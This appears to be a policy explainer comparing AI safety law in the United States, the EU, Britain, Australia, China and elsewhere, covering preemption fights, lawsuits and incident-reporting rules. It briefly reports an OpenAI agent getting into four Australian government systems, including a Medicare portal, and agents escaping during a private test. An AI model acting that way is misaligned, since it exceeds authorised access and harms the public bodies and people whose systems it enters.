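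Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because that is how many it takes to end debate. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if they had the smallest possible majorities, every Democrat voted yes and nobody was absent. Each extra Democratic seat reduces that number by one.

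| | House (218 Democrats) | Senate (51 Democrats) |
|---|---|---|
| To pass a bill that Trump will sign | 0 | 9 |
| To override his veto | 72 | 16 |

Congress has overridden only about 7% of the vetoes that it had a chance to override. Seventy-two is a very large number of House Republicans to vote against their own president, even on a subject that divides the party. So a bill that Trump firmly opposes will almost certainly not become law before his term ends in January 2029.

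The veto also affects bills that Trump never rejects. Senators who expect a veto have less reason to spend months on the details, and Republicans who privately like a bill are less likely to annoy the president over one they expect to fail. The veto gives Trump a say in the wording too, because negotiators will want to know what he would sign.

Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs. The annual defence bill is the usual choice. Trump vetoed it in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term. But party leaders are reluctant to risk military pay over a separate dispute, so they tend to drop anything too many members dislike.

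Trump might not veto a frontier law. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, a narrow and popular law that deals partly with AI. He also wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, so he might accept safety duties in exchange. The most likely candidate is perhaps a law limited to biological and nuclear weapons, with tests by government scientists and a right to go to court, because Cruz and Klobuchar have already discussed something close to it. A law requiring a licence for every frontier model would be much less likely, since Trump's June order explicitly states that it doesn't authorise such licensing.

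## Can American states keep their own AI laws?

States can keep their AI laws unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Trump has said he wants a federal AI law to replace the states' laws. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

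### Fifteen days or 72 hours

Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York requires a report within 72 hours. A developer loses control of a model at noon on 1 March and notices immediately.

If the federal law is a floor, states may require more. The company must report to New York by noon on 4 March and to the federal government by 16 March, and it could send both the same report on the 4th. If the federal law is a ceiling, New York can't enforce its deadline, so the company can wait until 16 March. New York may then receive no report unless the federal law entitles it to a copy.

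| | Federal law 15 days, state law 72 hours | Federal law 72 hours, state law 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | State report within 72 hours, federal report within 15 days | Federal report within 72 hours, state report within 15 days |
| Federal ceiling | Federal report within 15 days | Federal report within 72 hours |
| Congress doesn't say | Probably both reports, but a court may have to decide | Almost certainly both reports |

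When Congress doesn't say whether a federal law overrides state law, judges ask whether a company can obey both and whether the state's rule would frustrate what Congress was trying to do. Here the company can obey both by meeting the state's earlier deadline. But it could argue that Congress chose 15 days to give engineers time to find out what happened. A similar argument worked in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices.

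States can also reduce the duplication themselves. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own.

### The clause in Congress

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have published two versions of a preemption clause. The first, in their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The second is in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July after seven weeks of complaints and suggestions.

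| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would displace | Rules on developing AI models, probably including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Developers' duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, where these concern catastrophic risk |
| State rules it would leave alone | General laws, and rules for products already in use, such as companion chatbots | General laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and rules for the state's own use of AI |
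| Duration | Three years | No end date |

The July clause is narrower but has no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that it would restrict the states permanently. An expiry date matters more here than in most laws, because nobody knows what will make a model dangerous in 2030.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. "New" could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, or duties that a state creates after the bill passes. Under the second reading, SB 53 might survive. The sponsors clearly don't intend that, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. But a judge would start from the words of the statute.

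SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive in any case, since they fall outside the three areas. State lawsuits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws also look fairly safe, because those laws don't single out AI developers. But Just Security, an online law journal, warns that courts may read exceptions for "generally applicable" laws in a way Congress didn't expect. It traces the phrase to cases about religious freedom.

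The federal duties would be stricter in several ways than the state duties they would replace. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would be much more likely to require a report. The heavier duties would apply to a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years, which includes some start-ups that the states' $500 million revenue threshold does not cover. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $30 million for a violation that lasted 30 days, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

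The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three states has. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then 90 days at a time. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and enforce the federal penalties themselves. California, for example, would lose its own law but could still sue a developer for breaking the federal one.

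The bill's ban on state rules has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. For most of that year, a developer could be free of both duties under state and federal law. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready, a change that would be easy to write into the bill.

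The other gap concerns smaller models. Federal officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so some dangerous models might fall below it as training became more efficient. States might still be able to demand disclosures about those models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. But its ban on state incident-reporting rules refers to any "AI model". If that wording is taken literally, a state couldn't require a small developer to report an accident, even if no federal law required the report.

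The July bill went to two House committees. On 19 November, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan said she had released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow. States and companies will need that text before they can tell what state law would survive, because much in the July bill depended on single words.

### One rule or fifty

Supporters of a ceiling point out that a developer usually sells one model to the whole country. If California demands a safeguard, customers in Texas get it too, although they can't vote in California. The cost of complying with separate state laws also adds up. If a full audit cost $5 million and all 50 states required their own, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend half of it on audits.

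Only Illinois has an audit law so far, though that argument is a good one against having fifty. The three frontier laws share most of their wording, and a company that meets New York's deadline for incidents will normally meet California's. States disagree most about chatbots, including what counts as a companion, how to check ages and whether a chatbot may remember earlier conversations. Both versions of the clause would remove the state rules that conflict least, while leaving most of the chatbot laws in place. The reason is political, since hardly any legislator wants to vote against a child-safety law.

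Defenders of state laws say that states can try different things and copy what works. This argument would be easier to accept if states measured the results more often.

Illinois's audits are due to start in 2028 and will show whether an outside auditor can tell if a frontier developer keeps its promises. If Congress passed a ceiling on state AI rules in 2027, those audits would never begin, though the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would provide some of the same evidence.

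The states also argue that Congress may block their laws and then do nothing. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal at least offers federal safety rules in return. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called their June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The July version addresses much of that objection, and would address more of it if the preemption started later and had an end date.

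### The president's order

After Congress declined to act, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It targets state AI laws in several ways.

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considers onerous. States with such laws can lose leftover money from a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, and agencies can ask a state not to enforce its AI law while it receives certain other grants.
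- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would displace state AI laws, with exemptions for child safety, data centres and states' own purchases and use of AI.

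The exemption for child safety limits what the White House may propose to Congress, but it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a law that protects children.

None of this repeals any state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself override state law, but a president's order can do so only if Congress has given him that power. A developer that violated SB 53 the day after Trump signed could still have been fined. Federal agencies also need authority from Congress. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Communications Commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because Congress had not authorised the commission to impose one.

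So the task force has to persuade judges, and its arguments are not especially strong. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unlawfully burden interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations displace state laws, but hardly any federal regulations cover frontier AI, so a state law has little to conflict with. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, said of an earlier draft that the Justice Department would use litigation to create a federal standard instead of enforcing one that Congress had passed (IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*).

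The threat to withhold funding may work better, since the federal government can do that without first winning a lawsuit against the state. But Congress controls spending, and courts expect it to set any conditions on federal grants clearly. A state that lost broadband money over a chatbot law would have a good case that Congress never approved that condition.

The attorney general created the task force in January 2026. In March the White House sent Congress its proposal, and Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised companies to keep complying with state laws in the meantime. The Justice Department has since taken part in cases that xAI had started in Colorado and Minnesota. These efforts don't seem to have deterred states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating more six months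 after the order. The governor of Illinois signed that state's frontier law in July.

### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law was the only one the order criticised by name. The law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers of AI used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The order claimed that the law might force AI models to produce false results so that no group fared worse than another.

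Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it when he signed it, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to start in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people when software helped make a decision about them and explaining the result.

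No court ruled on whether the original Colorado law was constitutional. Local companies and the governor had been asking for a weaker law since 2024. The federal case probably added to that pressure, so the repeal isn't clearly a victory for the task force. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal from July that singled out the Colorado law even though the state had already repealed it.

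### When a disclosure or a limit violates free speech

A state law can also fail under the First Amendment, which limits governments' power to stop people and companies from speaking or to force them to speak. How much a state has to prove to defend its law depends on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | What the state usually has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without undue burden (*Zauderer*, 1985) | A notice that a chatbot is not human |
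| Restricts truthful advertising | That the rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes little further than it needs to (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | A limit on how a company advertises a companion app |
| Restricts or compels other speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it (strict scrutiny) | A ban on telling a child "I missed you", if a chatbot's words count as speech |

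States usually win under *Zauderer* and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so much of the argument is about which test applies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, so they applied strict scrutiny and sided with X.

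The frontier laws fall somewhere between that law and a plain notice, because they require developers to disclose facts, such as who tested a model and when, but also judgements, such as whether the model poses a catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that the state is making it publish an opinion by requiring those judgements. I think the frameworks are easier to defend, since in them a company only describes its own procedures.

 

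Courts would review limits on what a chatbot tells children more strictly if its output is speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Studies had found a correlation between the games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused it. Much of the research on chatbots and emotional dependence also shows only a correlation. States have more freedom to keep sexual material from minors, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. An age check for a homework assistant would be harder to justify on those grounds, because nearly everything the assistant writes is lawful for children to read.

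### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The best-known ruling on this comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots wrote, just as they have a right to receive films and video games.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to other media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. Nobody at Character.AI chose what the chatbot told Sewell in the way a screenwriter chooses each line to convey something.

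There are decent replies to the argument that chatbot output is never speech. Developers shape a chatbot's character through training and instructions, and readers can learn from a text or be moved by it no matter who or what produced it. Such a rule would also let a state forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, which should worry people who support the rule as a way to protect children.

Judge Conway also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, which she distinguished from claims about ideas in the conversations. That distinction could help states. Adam's Law limits how long a child can use a chatbot, whatever the conversation is about, so it should be easier to defend than New York's ban on flattery.

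The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court considered it. Whether a chatbot's output is speech therefore remains undecided, and another judge is free to disagree with Judge Conway.

### xAI against California

xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, days before AB 2013, the law on disclosing training data, took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

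He accepted that details of a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that it used particular datasets its competitors didn't know about. On free speech, he saw nothing in the law that tried to influence what xAI's chatbot said. The law asks what went into a model, which is closer to a list of ingredients than to the opinions at stake in *X Corp.*

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California has told the court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360. Judge Bernal's ruling was only a prediction about who would probably win. A developer that could point to one specific secret dataset might do better, and nobody has yet decided how much detail California can demand before a summary gives a secret away. If the Ninth Circuit explains which free-speech test applies, its answer will also matter for SB 53.

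### xAI against Minnesota

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026 over the state's ban on nudification tools. It argued that the law restricts speech based on its content and covers far too much lawful expression. Two days later, it asked for an emergency order, with the law due to take effect on 1 August.

Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, noting that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on whether to suspend the law, but argued that Minnesota's rules go further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

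On 4 September the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the rest of the case. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on the company's delay. He also found that xAI would suffer no harm that a later victory couldn't repair, and that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. xAI appealed the same day.

The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so the ruling leaves open whether the ban violates the First Amendment, whether it can apply to a picture altered with the subject's consent, and whether a company can owe $500,000 for an image it tried to prevent. Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss the case, but the judge put that request on hold.

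Other companies will probably learn from xAI's timing. New York's chatbot law is due to start on 1 January, and a company that waits until the last week of December to challenge it can expect a judge to ask why the case is urgent.

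## How do governments outside the United States differ on AI safety law?

A company challenging the EU's AI Act in court is less likely to win than xAI is in Minnesota, because European courts usually protect commercial speech less than American courts do. Companies have done better with legislators. In 2026, after long complaints from industry, the EU postponed the Act's most demanding requirements.

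### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal but heavily regulated, and include sorting CVs, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting surgeons. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes are mostly about transparency, and almost no rules apply to spam filters. General-purpose models have separate rules, because their developers can't know everything people will do with them.

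Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a program that ranks job applicants. Under the EU's high-risk rules, it must look for dangers throughout the program's life, check that its training data is representative, keep logs, and design the program so that a person can overrule it. The firm then certifies its own compliance and registers the program in an EU database. No official examines the program before it goes on sale. A customer that sells the program under its own name or substantially modifies it takes on the maker's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

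The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
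| Ninth ban, on nudification and child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The best argument for delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and without a standard the firm in Lyon would have had to guess what the Act meant by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission also wanted to cut costs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the projected saving at €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a wider package that also changes privacy and cookie rules.

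The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never came. The European Parliament and the member countries preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the same argument for delay will apply in 2027.

More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package as a rollback of digital rights. In hiring, for example, if programs across the EU wrongly rejected 50,000 applicants a month and the duties would prevent one in ten of those mistakes, a sixteen-month delay would mean 80,000 more people wrongly turned away. Nobody has measured either number, so the actual harm could be far smaller or larger.

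The Commission's proposed delay may exempt some systems permanently. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, and the proposal moved that cut-off along with the deadline. A firm that sells its ranking program in November 2027 and leaves the design alone might never have to comply.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the delay because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed these requirements instead of fixing them. This is a little harsh, since the amendments also simplify some duties for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes. But she is right that postponing a badly designed duty doesn't improve it.

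The delay did not affect the rules for frontier models, and the EU AI Office's powers over their developers took effect in August as planned. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities supervise most other AI products, but the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for many products that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise a homework helper built on another company's model. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that representatives of the member countries met on 17 September to discuss enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents.

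### Britain's missing bill

Britain has no frontier AI law. The Labour Party promised one in its 2024 manifesto, for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Regulators apply existing law to AI in their own sectors, so the financial regulator deals with a bank's chatbot and the medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent.

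A committee of MPs from three parties called this inadequate in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an accident, or settle what happens if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a release, and recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

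Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
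- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham read MPs parts of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the four principles echoed the committee's report. But the committee wanted a law, whereas Burnham wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 brings together the governments of the largest economies, including the United States and China, and its declarations aren't legally binding.

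Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained on 6 December why the government won't legislate first. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he feared such a law would lead companies to withhold their best models from Britain. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

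Reynolds's fear that developers would leave Britain seems exaggerated for models already on sale. Britain makes up a little over 3% of the world economy. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue earned 3% of it there, leaving would cost $600 million a year, far more than a test costing perhaps $5 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell in the EU, where the rules are stricter. Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

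The worry about early access is more reasonable, because a developer earns little by showing an unreleased model to British scientists and could stop with almost no financial loss. Parliament could make access compulsory for models sold in Britain, but a developer could wait until just before a model's British release to hand it over, months after American officials had seen it.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has argued for expertise before legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until the government created four factory inspectors in 1833. This is a good argument for funding the institute, but those inspectors had the legal right to enter any mill and could enforce the rules, while the institute's scientists can do neither. Narayan also said the government would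 "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had already written that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

Some British rules may come through other laws. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers are also considering how to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Under the bill alone, a hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the agent's developer apparently would not.

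The British government is moving faster on chatbots. The Online Safety Act of 2023 already covers those that search the live internet or let users share what they produce. It does not cover chatbots that do neither, so Ofcom, the regulator, could investigate the social network X over sexualised images from Grok but could not treat the separate Grok service the same way. On 8 December ministers opened a consultation on closing this gap, using a power that Parliament granted earlier in the year. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The rules would cover a chatbot that encouraged a child to kill himself, but probably not one that told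 him every day that it loved him. Regulations are due in 2027.

### How the Medicare breach changed Australia's plans

In 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In December 2025, it dropped them and turned away from a general AI law, publishing a national AI plan that relied on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into four government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the government in mid-September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and official releases, says OpenAI sent the warning as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox and used AI to help write it. The company has since apologised.

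On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Companies could be penalised for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

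Several of those recommendations are only that officials consider an idea. One such idea is a new crime, which a company would commit if its model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which the company must prove that it had adequate procedures. Drafters of the AI offence will have to decide whether prosecutors or developers carry this burden of proof, which could determine the outcome of most cases.

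Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, describes an Australian effort that began before the breach. The breach reinforced it by giving ministers an example that voters could understand, even though Albanese called its direct effects minor and said there was no sign that anyone's personal details had been taken.

A reporting deadline would have fixed only part of the problem. Even if OpenAI had learned of the breach on 31 August, a 72-hour rule would have brought the warning by 3 September, about twelve days sooner than it came. But the rule would not have shortened the weeks from June to August when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. The proposed duty to maintain security controls during development matters more for that period.

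Critics in Australia mostly want stricter rules. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, says the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich to fear fines. The Australian Computer Society asks who will carry out the independent tests. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

### China's checks before launch

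China regulated chatbots before any of these countries did. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can delay the launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the national filing.

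A Chinese technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out what the assessment involves. The company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also keeps a list of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on the first list and no more than 5% of those on the second. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. China has since adopted a similar national standard.

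China's measures are partly intended for political control. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, and they also prohibit discrimination and breaches of privacy. A chatbot can therefore fail the same test for insulting women or for accurately describing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This makes China's system hard to copy elsewhere, though testing for needless refusals as well as dangerous answers is a good idea.

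Chinese companies rarely criticise the regulator openly, but they have some influence. Draft rules from April 2023 required AI output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. After companies and academics commented, the final version asked developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. China also put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and later dropped it in favour of narrower rules.

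The 2023 measures exempt research and internal use. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped during a private test, as OpenAI's did, the general law on hacking would apply instead of these measures. Government advisers have addressed loss of control in a voluntary safety framework. China is therefore stricter than California about what a public chatbot may say, and in some ways looser about what a developer must disclose about catastrophic risk.

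### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It supports the industry and sets duties for "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care, hiring and lending. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the American laws, must assess and reduce risks and monitor for accidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

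The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about half a minute. Start-ups still complained that the definitions were unclear, and few said they had a plan for complying. Human rights lawyers objected that the Act mainly protects "users", a term that covers the hospital or bank that buys an AI system more clearly than the patient or borrower assessed with it.

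Japan's law, passed in May 2025, has no fines. It sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate and give advice when AI has harmed people's rights. The government said it wanted to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Newspaper publishers have been among the groups most unhappy with the law, because they want stronger protection against AI companies that use their articles.

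Companies in Japan often follow official guidance that they could legally ignore, while a developer in California has less reason to do so. South Korea's law is binding, but its fines are small, so officials there also rely on companies' concern for their reputations.

### Canada and India

Canada's first attempt at an AI law lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, appointed AI minister that spring, said he would put less emphasis on regulation. The Tumbler Ridge shooting increased political pressure to regulate, and the government introduced its chatbot bill four months later. The bill would not create general rules for training frontier models.

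India decided in November 2025 that it didn't need a separate AI law yet. Its guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments so that regulation doesn't slow adoption. But in February 2026 it tightened its binding rules on synthetic media. Platforms must label AI-made content and, after an official order, remove unlawful material within three hours instead of 36. Digital rights groups warned that platforms with so little time would remove lawful posts too.

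| | Binding force | Timing | Main regulator | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding, with large fines | In stages from 2025 to 2028 | AI Office and national authorities | Specific duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Britain | No general AI law | Chatbot rules due in 2027; no date for a frontier law | Existing regulators | Voluntary testing |
| China | Binding for public services | Since 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | No separate threshold |
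| South Korea | Binding, with small fines | January 2026, with fines delayed | Science ministry | Specific duties from 10²⁶ operations |
| Japan | No penalties | 2025 | AI headquarters under the prime minister | Guidance |
| Australia | Planned | Bill due in 2027 | New safety regulator | Planned checks and incident reports |
| Canada | Chatbot bill in Parliament | Undecided | Planned for online services | No specific law |
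| India | Binding for synthetic media | February 2026 | IT ministry | Guidelines |

### Whether one country's rules spread

Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Her argument depends on whether a company can easily make separate versions for different markets.

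An AI developer can vary some parts of its product by location, but not others. If it fixes a dangerous ability in the model itself to satisfy the EU, Australians benefit too, just as Texans benefit from a Californian safeguard. But it can easily set notices, time limits and age checks by location. It can also hold a product back from one market, as Meta did in 2024 when it declined to offer some of its models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

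Companies responded to EU privacy law in different ways. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which put them outside the regulation.

Reports to regulators spread the least across borders. If a European law makes OpenAI tell the AI Office about an accident, the Australian government doesn't learn of it unless the office passes the report on. This is one reason for Australia to want its own reporting rule, even if most developers already follow Europe's.

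China's rules may reach other countries differently, because Chinese developers publish many models that anyone can download, and some political training stays in the weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center is part of a rival government, but users in many countries have seen similar answers. Pupils at a school in Brazil that runs such a model may get answers shaped by Chinese law, even though that law doesn't apply to the school.

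### What Trump and Xi agreed

Reynolds argued that the AI race is largely between the United States and China, so their talks matter to every government waiting for an international agreement. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

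The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

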